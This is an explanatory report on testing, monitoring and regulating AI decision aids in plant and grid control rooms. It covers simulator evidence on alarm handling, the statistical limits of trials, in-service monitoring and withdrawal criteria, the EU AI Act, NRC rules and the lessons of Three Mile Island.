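In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 participants across all four groups. In the second scenario, the AI group's incidents had milder consequences, but its failure rate was not detectably lower in any scenario. The researchers used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the alarm flood.

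| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm priorities | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms, AI | 31% | 45% |

Two models based on the same experiment disagree, with one ranking the AI group third and the other ranking it first. The groups were too small to show which ranking is right. With 21 people in each, the comparison was likely to detect an effect of the AI only if it was very large, such as a fall in the failure rate from 65% to 25%.

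Giving the alarms priorities was the only single change that detectably reduced failures in the alarm flood. This result is uncertain because the researchers ran 31 statistical tests on that pair of groups, and one or two would probably have looked significant by chance.

The experiments also show why pass criteria should be absolute. In the first two scenarios, the researchers called a participant's performance "optimal" if their recovery time was in the fastest quarter and "poor" if it was in the slower half. This ranks participants against each other but doesn't show whether any of them recovered fast enough to be safe.

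### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload but may also have reduced situation awareness. Their evidence for lower workload is weak. Participants with the AI reported less frustration, and their heart rates were slightly lower, but the overall NASA-TLX scores of the two groups did not differ detectably.

The AI group scored lower on the situation awareness questions asked during the run, while self-ratings of awareness showed no detectable difference. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that awareness increased with the AI, but in their results it was lower on both measures.

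The groups also answered different questions. Researchers asked participants without the AI which of two alarms they should verify first and why, but asked the AI group what the decision support system was about. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the groups without the AI answered at set times, mostly in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while the AI group answered right after specific actions. The lower scores may therefore reflect the questions as well as the AI.

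A loss of awareness is still plausible. Eye tracking showed that some participants looked almost only at the AI's advice, while others checked it against the procedures. But the experiments did not test the consequences of such a loss, because no scenario removed the AI or left it with a wrong diagnosis. The closest case was the second scenario, in which the AI first attributed the fault to the control valve and corrected its diagnosis ten seconds later.

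### Predicting failure from what operators do

Eye trackers and questionnaires are impractical on an ordinary shift, but control systems already log what operators do. Amazu and colleagues therefore tried to predict failure from measures such as the number of alarms, the number of displays opened and the response time. Their best model classified 89.5% of runs correctly, compared with 72% for always guessing "success".

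The number of alarms was the best predictor of failure, followed by the scenario. But the researchers counted alarms over the whole run, and an overheating reactor sets off more of them, so the count partly reflects the failure it is supposed to predict. Abbas and colleagues used a model that processes the logs as they develop, and it identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance.

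The AI improved reaction time more than any other measure, but reaction time did not help to predict failure in either of the models in *Managing the unexpected*. If reaction time had been the main pass criterion in a trial, the aid would have passed on a measure with no visible link to the outcome. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did predict failure, but they gave those ratings after the scenario, when they probably knew how it had gone.

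A model like this would work much worse in a real control room, where failures are rare. The best model caught 78% of failures and wrongly flagged about 6% of successes. If crews failed in one event out of 100, only about 12% of its warnings would be right, and supervisors would soon ignore them. The model would be more useful in training, where failures are common and a false warning does little harm.

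### What students can show about licensed crews

Researchers test students because licensed operators are scarce. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) point out in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from too few participants. The NRC has therefore studied when students can stand in for operators.

Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that students in a simulator could do simple tasks, such as checking a value, watching for a change or operating a control, with a workload similar to operators'. To make the difficulty comparable, the researchers had reduced the number of controls on the students' panels by 43%. A researcher played the supervisor, which kept the runs similar.

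This supports using students to compare displays or find confusing buttons. It does not show that students would notice a wrong diagnosis, because that depends on knowing how a real leak behaves. Students might miss errors that an operator would catch. They also lack the long experience that can make operators overconfident and the established skills that operators can lose, so testing with students could make an AI look safer than it would be with an experienced crew.

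Some findings from this research are still useful to a test team. Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's approval with automation that proceeds unless the operator objects. The more automated version did not consistently lower workload and sometimes raised it, particularly in simpler tasks. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. A plant could use students to find such problems early, then reserve its operators' time for scenarios in which the AI is wrong.

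### How much a trial can prove

Suppose eight crews each handle three leaks in which the aid is wrong, and they catch the error all 24 times. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

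For 24 runs without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 12%, so such a trial does not rule out a crew that misses one AI error in nine. With one failure in the 24 runs, the limit rises to 18%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the crews would need about 300 runs without a failure, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. Eight crews each doing 20 runs a year would take almost 19 years to complete 3,000 runs.

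The runs are not fully independent either, because a crew that misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If results from the same crew have a correlation of 0.5, the 24 runs contain about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the limit is 22%. Testing more crews is therefore better than giving the same crews more runs.

Engineers can estimate the accident rate from two separate tests instead of proving it in one trial. They can run the AI alone on thousands of simulated leaks to measure its error rate, and test the crews only to find out how often they miss its errors. In the example from the risk assessment, the AI is wrong in 6% of leaks. If crews miss at most 12% of its errors, they act on a wrong diagnosis in at most about 0.7% of leaks. With 12 leaks a year and a shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands, that means at most one serious accident in about 12,000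 years, which would meet a limit of one in 10,000 years.

With the 22% figure, however, the result is only one in 6,300 years, and the plant would need more crews or another safeguard. This calculation accounts for the dependence between human and AI errors, because the crews face leaks that the AI has already got wrong. It is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the AI's real ones.

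Comparing the new system with the current control room also takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a team needs about 200 runs with each system. A typical trial can therefore reveal serious flaws and large differences, but it cannot show that a small risk has become smaller. It also tests crews in their first weeks with the AI, before their habits settle.

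### What to monitor in service

Managers should start recording the measures below several months before the AI is introduced, so that they have a baseline for comparison. The limits are examples for a plant with an alarm filter and a leak aid.

| Measure | Review the system if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate, with and without the filter | The worst ten minutes exceed the usual targets, or the number of hidden alarms keeps rising | A lower rate may mean a calmer plant or a filter that hides too much |
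| Share of true alerts that operators act on, and how quickly | The share falls by ten percentage points | Operators may acknowledge an alarm only to silence it, or may have dealt with the problem before it sounded |
| Override rate (how often operators reject the AI's advice) | It halves or doubles | A fall may mean a better AI or less checking |
| Accuracy on a random sample of cases | The AI is wrong in 12 or more out of 100 | Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may simply agree with it |
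| Planted errors that crews miss in the simulator | Crews miss more than half | Crews are more suspicious in a simulator than on a quiet night shift |
| Leak diagnosis in drills without the AI | Crews are slower or less accurate than before the AI arrived | Crews can prepare for a drill that they know about |

Response rates are hard to interpret even in an experiment. In the formaldehyde plant's alarm flood, participants with prioritised alarms acknowledged more alarms than those without priorities and failed less often. In the first scenario, the AI group acknowledged fewer alarms, mainly because it had fewer to acknowledge. Managers should therefore look at which alarms operators responded to and what they did next.

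The override rate is even more ambiguous. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, operators catch 80% of its errors, and they never reject correct advice. They override it in 8% of cases. A year later the rate is 4%. If the AI's error rate has halved and operators still catch 80% of its errors, one error gets through in every 100 cases. If the AI is unchanged but operators now catch only 40% of its errors, six get through. Managers need the sampled cases and the planted errors to tell which has happened.

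The sample must include advice that operators accepted and alarms that the filter hid. Reviewers should reach their own answer before they see the AI's and should not treat what the operator did as the correct answer.

A monthly sample of 100 cases gives only a rough warning. If the AI is normally wrong 6% of the time, a sample will reach the review limit of 12 errors by chance about once in five years, so there will be few needless reviews. But if the error rate doubles to 12%, a month's sample has only a slightly better than even chance of reaching that limit. Engineers should therefore also add up results over several months. For the leak aid, they would have to rely mostly on simulated cases.

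Results from planted errors are just as rough. If crews miss six out of 20 in a year, the true miss rate could be from 12% to 54%. Crews that meet an AI error in every training session will learn to look for one. Trainers should mix the errors into sessions where the AI is mostly right, and vary them so that crews do not just learn to recognise last year's example.

### Deciding when to withdraw the AI

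A plant should decide in advance what happens when a measure passes its limit, and who has the authority to act. Otherwise, after a year of good results, managers who depend on the savings from the AI may be tempted to explain away a bad month. Passing most limits should lead to a review, because a single measure can change for harmless reasons. During the review, managers can restrict the AI, for example by requiring a separate reading before the crew acts on any diagnosis.

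Some events justify withdrawing the AI at once, such as a wrong diagnosis that nearly led to a dangerous action and that engineers cannot explain, or an update that the supplier installed without telling the plant. Before the AI is put back into service, crews should repeat at least the scenarios in which it is wrong or unavailable.

Switching off the AI is safe only if the crew can still do the work without it. If drills show that crews have become slow at diagnosing leaks, a plant that switches off a faulty aid may have to bring in extra operators or run at lower power until the crews have practised. Managers should therefore treat a poor result in a drill without the AI as urgent even when the AI is working well, because it means they are losing the option of switching it off safely.

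## Meeting the rules and foreseeing how they change behaviour

Some of this testing and monitoring is also a legal duty. The duties depend on the industry and the country, and several are changing.

| Rule | Control rooms it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Electricity, gas, water, heating and road traffic, at companies that a government has designated as critical | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
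| US pipeline control room rule | Gas and hazardous liquid pipelines | In force since 2010 |
| British major-hazard regulations | Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites | In force since 2015 |
| US nuclear rules, Part 50 | Existing reactors | In force, but the regulator has been rewriting its rules |
| US nuclear rules, Part 53 | Reactors whose developers choose this route | In force since 29 April 2026 |

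### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the law's term for over-reliance.

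Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. A grid company that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late (*Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It weakened an existing duty to teach staff about AI, which applies to every company that uses it. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level.

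Grid control rooms clearly fall under the high-risk duties, but nuclear and air traffic control rooms may not. The critical infrastructure category leaves out oil refining and the nuclear parts of power plants, and air traffic has its own EU rules. A refinery's alarm filter could still count as high-risk under product safety law.

It is hard to determine which grid tools count as safety components. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, which rules out demand forecasting. The guidelines include a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but exclude a very similar tool because an operator checks the anomalies.

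The draft also excludes a tool that warns the control centre of coming outages, on the grounds that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages. Operators who rely on the tool may stop looking for trouble themselves, and its silence could then mislead them, as the silence of FirstEnergy's alarm system did in 2003. The July amendment, which came after the draft, supports this objection. It states that an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its job is only to assist users.

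The Commission states in its companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Meanwhile, a company unsure how to classify a tool should record the reasons for its choice.

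Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, without an outside body. Instructions, logs and training records can show that oversight exists, but the Act does not specify how many of the AI's errors people must catch. Tests with planted errors would give much better evidence of whether oversight works.

### Pipelines and British major-hazard sites

The US pipeline safety regulator adopted its control room rule (49 CFR 192.631 and 195.446) in December 2009. Each company must have a written alarm management plan. At least once a month, it must identify safety-related points that have given false alarms, or whose alarms were inhibited for longer than the work required. Once a year, it must verify the alarm set points and review each controller's workload. Records of these reviews are the main evidence of compliance.

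If an AI filter hides alarms, the monthly review would probably have to cover them. It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI that uses a learned score to warn of leaks, because the rule defines an alarm by safety limits that the company has set. The company could treat the AI's threshold as a set point, but an annual check would be too infrequent for a model that its supplier updates every few months.

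Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations set a goal instead. A site must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to demonstrate this to the regulator. The most hazardous sites do so in a safety report, which they review at least every five years and after significant changes. HSE expects alarm systems to suit human capabilities and limitations, and warns that moving control to a central room can harm communication and leave operators without a hands-on overview of the plant. The regulations contain no separate test for AI, so a refinery that uses AI to filter alarms would have to argue that operators can still respond in time, and inspectors would have to judge that argument.

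### Three Mile Island

Much of US nuclear regulation on control rooms stems from the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission under John Kemeny reconstructed the accident in detail in its October 1979 report.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

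More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The pipe behind the valve was hot, which should have been a clue, but the operators knew a valve there had been leaking for some time and were used to high readings. Gauges for the tank that received the escaping water were on the back of the panel.

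The most misleading reading was the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. It rose while the reactor was losing water, because steam was forming in the cooling system and pushing water into the tank. No instrument showed the level in the reactor itself. The operators had learned from their training and procedures never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Someone closed a backup valve after about two hours and 20 minutes, too late to prevent severe damage to the core.

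The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. But it also blamed greatly deficient training and a control room badly designed for an emergency. The training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

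Besides the technical adviser, control room reviews and safety display, the NRC required plants to indicate relief valve positions directly and to adopt new emergency procedures. These procedures let crews respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the fault. An AI that identifies leaking pipes could undo part of this improvement if crews began to wait for its diagnosis before acting.

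### US nuclear rules since the accident

Before the accident, the NRC required one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 it set minimum crew sizes, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on shift.

NRC staff use *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3* to review a design's human factors. Its 12 elements include past operating experience, the division of work between people and machines, task analysis, staffing and training. Applicants support their case with analyses and simulator tests. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations requires an existing plant to determine whether it needs NRC approval before it adds an AI aid.

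The NRC approved Part 53, which is optional, in March 2026, during what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a wholesale revision of the agency's rules under an executive order. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives the effective date as 29 April 2026. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes its own minimum crew instead of meeting a fixed requirement, supports the proposal with human factors analyses and needs the NRC's approval.

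The main requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. The applicant must describe which safety functions it assigns to people, to automation and to the plant's physical design. The plant must show automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. It must also indicate directly whether important relief valves are open or closed, a requirement that dates back to the Three Mile Island accident. An AI that infers a valve's position from other readings would probably not meet this requirement.

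Part 53 applies to AI without naming it, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* define automation as any device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task. The rules do not specify how accurate an AI must be, or when updating it makes the approved staffing analysis out of date. A cautious plant would list the AI's version among the assumptions of its staffing plan.

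Part 53 has a separate, simpler operator licence for plants that can stay safe in an accident without operator action. Someone must still monitor a fuelled reactor continually and be able to shut it down at once. Bainbridge's objection to making people watch for rare events applies strongly here, since these operators would hardly ever need to act.

### How rules change alarms, checks and staffing

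The Three Mile Island crew reduced cooling partly because of a rule meant for other situations. Rules can also change behaviour more gradually, though the evidence for this is uneven.

If a regulator penalises missed events but not false alarms, engineers have a reason to choose low alarm thresholds. An engineer who answers only for the alert's own misses would choose setting A over setting B, even though the team in the simulation eventually missed more problems with A. Designers already favour low thresholds, and it is conjecture that legal penalties strengthen that preference. The pipeline rule's monthly review of false alarms helps counter the incentive to set thresholds low.

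There is better evidence that a required human check can turn into routine approval. Stein cites simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine after a false automated alert, although they had earlier said they would not. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defence system wrongly classified two friendly aircraft as threats. Its operators accepted the classification, and three people died. An analysis of these cases attributed them to training that had not emphasised independent checks. Experiments also suggest that people make fewer such errors when they feel personally responsible, but that having to follow a procedure does not have the same effect, so a compulsory signature may achieve little.

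Under the draft EU guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human approver, which avoids one bad incentive. But a tool is more likely to stay outside the category if it is only one precaution among several, so the guidelines give companies a reason to keep describing it that way even after operators depend on it. The AI Act as first adopted also exempts most systems already in service when the duties start, until their design changes significantly, so some companies may install a tool before December 2027 and then put off improving it. Both effects are conjecture, since the duties have not started.

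Staffing rules affect how much a company gains from automation. If the rules fix a minimum crew, automation cannot reduce staff below that number, but under Part 53 automation can help to justify a smaller crew. NRC staff set a precedent with NuScale's small reactor when they supported dropping the dedicated technical adviser, a position created after Three Mile Island. They relied on a staffing test, the control room's design, a second senior operator and the ample time the crew would have to call for help. Part 53 still requires access to someone with an engineering qualification, but that person can be off site. If a company uses an AI aid to justify a smaller crew, it may remove the person who would have checked the AI.

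Reporting rules determine which events other plants can learn from. The Davis-Besse event shows that a report is useless if nobody turns it into instructions, and the FAA's experience with immunity shows that fear of punishment discourages reporting. Part 53 requires plants to have a programme for evaluating and applying operating experience. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, defined as those that lead to outcomes such as death, major damage or serious disruption of infrastructure. An AI's wrong diagnosis usually does not qualify if the crew catches it in time, so other users of the same AI may never hear of it. Companies could fix this by agreeing to share such cases through the supplier.

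### AI in regulators' own work

Regulators can also over-rely on AI. Reviewers of a nuclear application have to read large technical submissions, and an AI can summarise them, check them against the rules and flag anomalies. Stein argues that reviewers may come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. Few regulators use AI this way on a large scale, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields.

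In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not reliably help, since accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline when biased advice came with them. On these figures, AI would improve average accuracy if its advice was biased in fewer than about one in five cases. But higher average accuracy is little reassurance in safety review, where the main purpose is to catch the rare application with a serious flaw.

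Reviewers have months to decide, and several people usually examine an application. Stein accepts that this helps but expects reviewers to lose practice and to assume that a colleague has checked the AI's work. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation failed to flag.

Stein recommends largely the same remedies as for control room crews, such as answering before seeing the AI's conclusion, practising without it and planting errors. Stein would also make a named person responsible for each judgement. If the applicant wrote its safety analysis with the same language model the regulator uses, both could miss the same errors. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a regulator could ask applicants which models they used.

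### Fixed requirements or required results

A prescriptive rule requires a company to install or do specific things, such as having four licensed people on shift. An outcome-based rule requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

The best argument for prescriptive rules is that inspectors can check compliance without trusting anyone's estimate. A company under pressure to cut costs cannot argue that its design is an exception. Being able to check without an estimate matters for AI aids because even a good simulator trial gives only a rough estimate of how often people and AI fail together. The professional society HFES wants the NRC to keep at least its current human factors rules and guidelines as new technologies arrive.

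Supporters of outcome-based rules can reply that a fixed requirement may be wrong for a new design. The NRC acknowledges that its 1983 crew sizes, set for large water-cooled reactors, could be too large or too small for other plants. A company can also meet a fixed requirement without achieving its purpose, for example when a human approver accepts everything. A rule that required crews to catch a given share of planted errors would expose this failure.

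For AI aids, regulators could reasonably combine prescriptive and outcome-based rules. They could prescribe safeguards that are easy to inspect and whose absence has already contributed to accidents, such as a warning when the alarm software stops and instruments that directly show the positions of important valves. They could set performance requirements where results depend on the particular crew and AI, such as how many of the AI's errors the crew catches, and require a new test after each major update. Regulators who rely on outcome-based rules need to be able to tell a sound test from a weak one, which gives them even more reason to keep their reviewers in practice.
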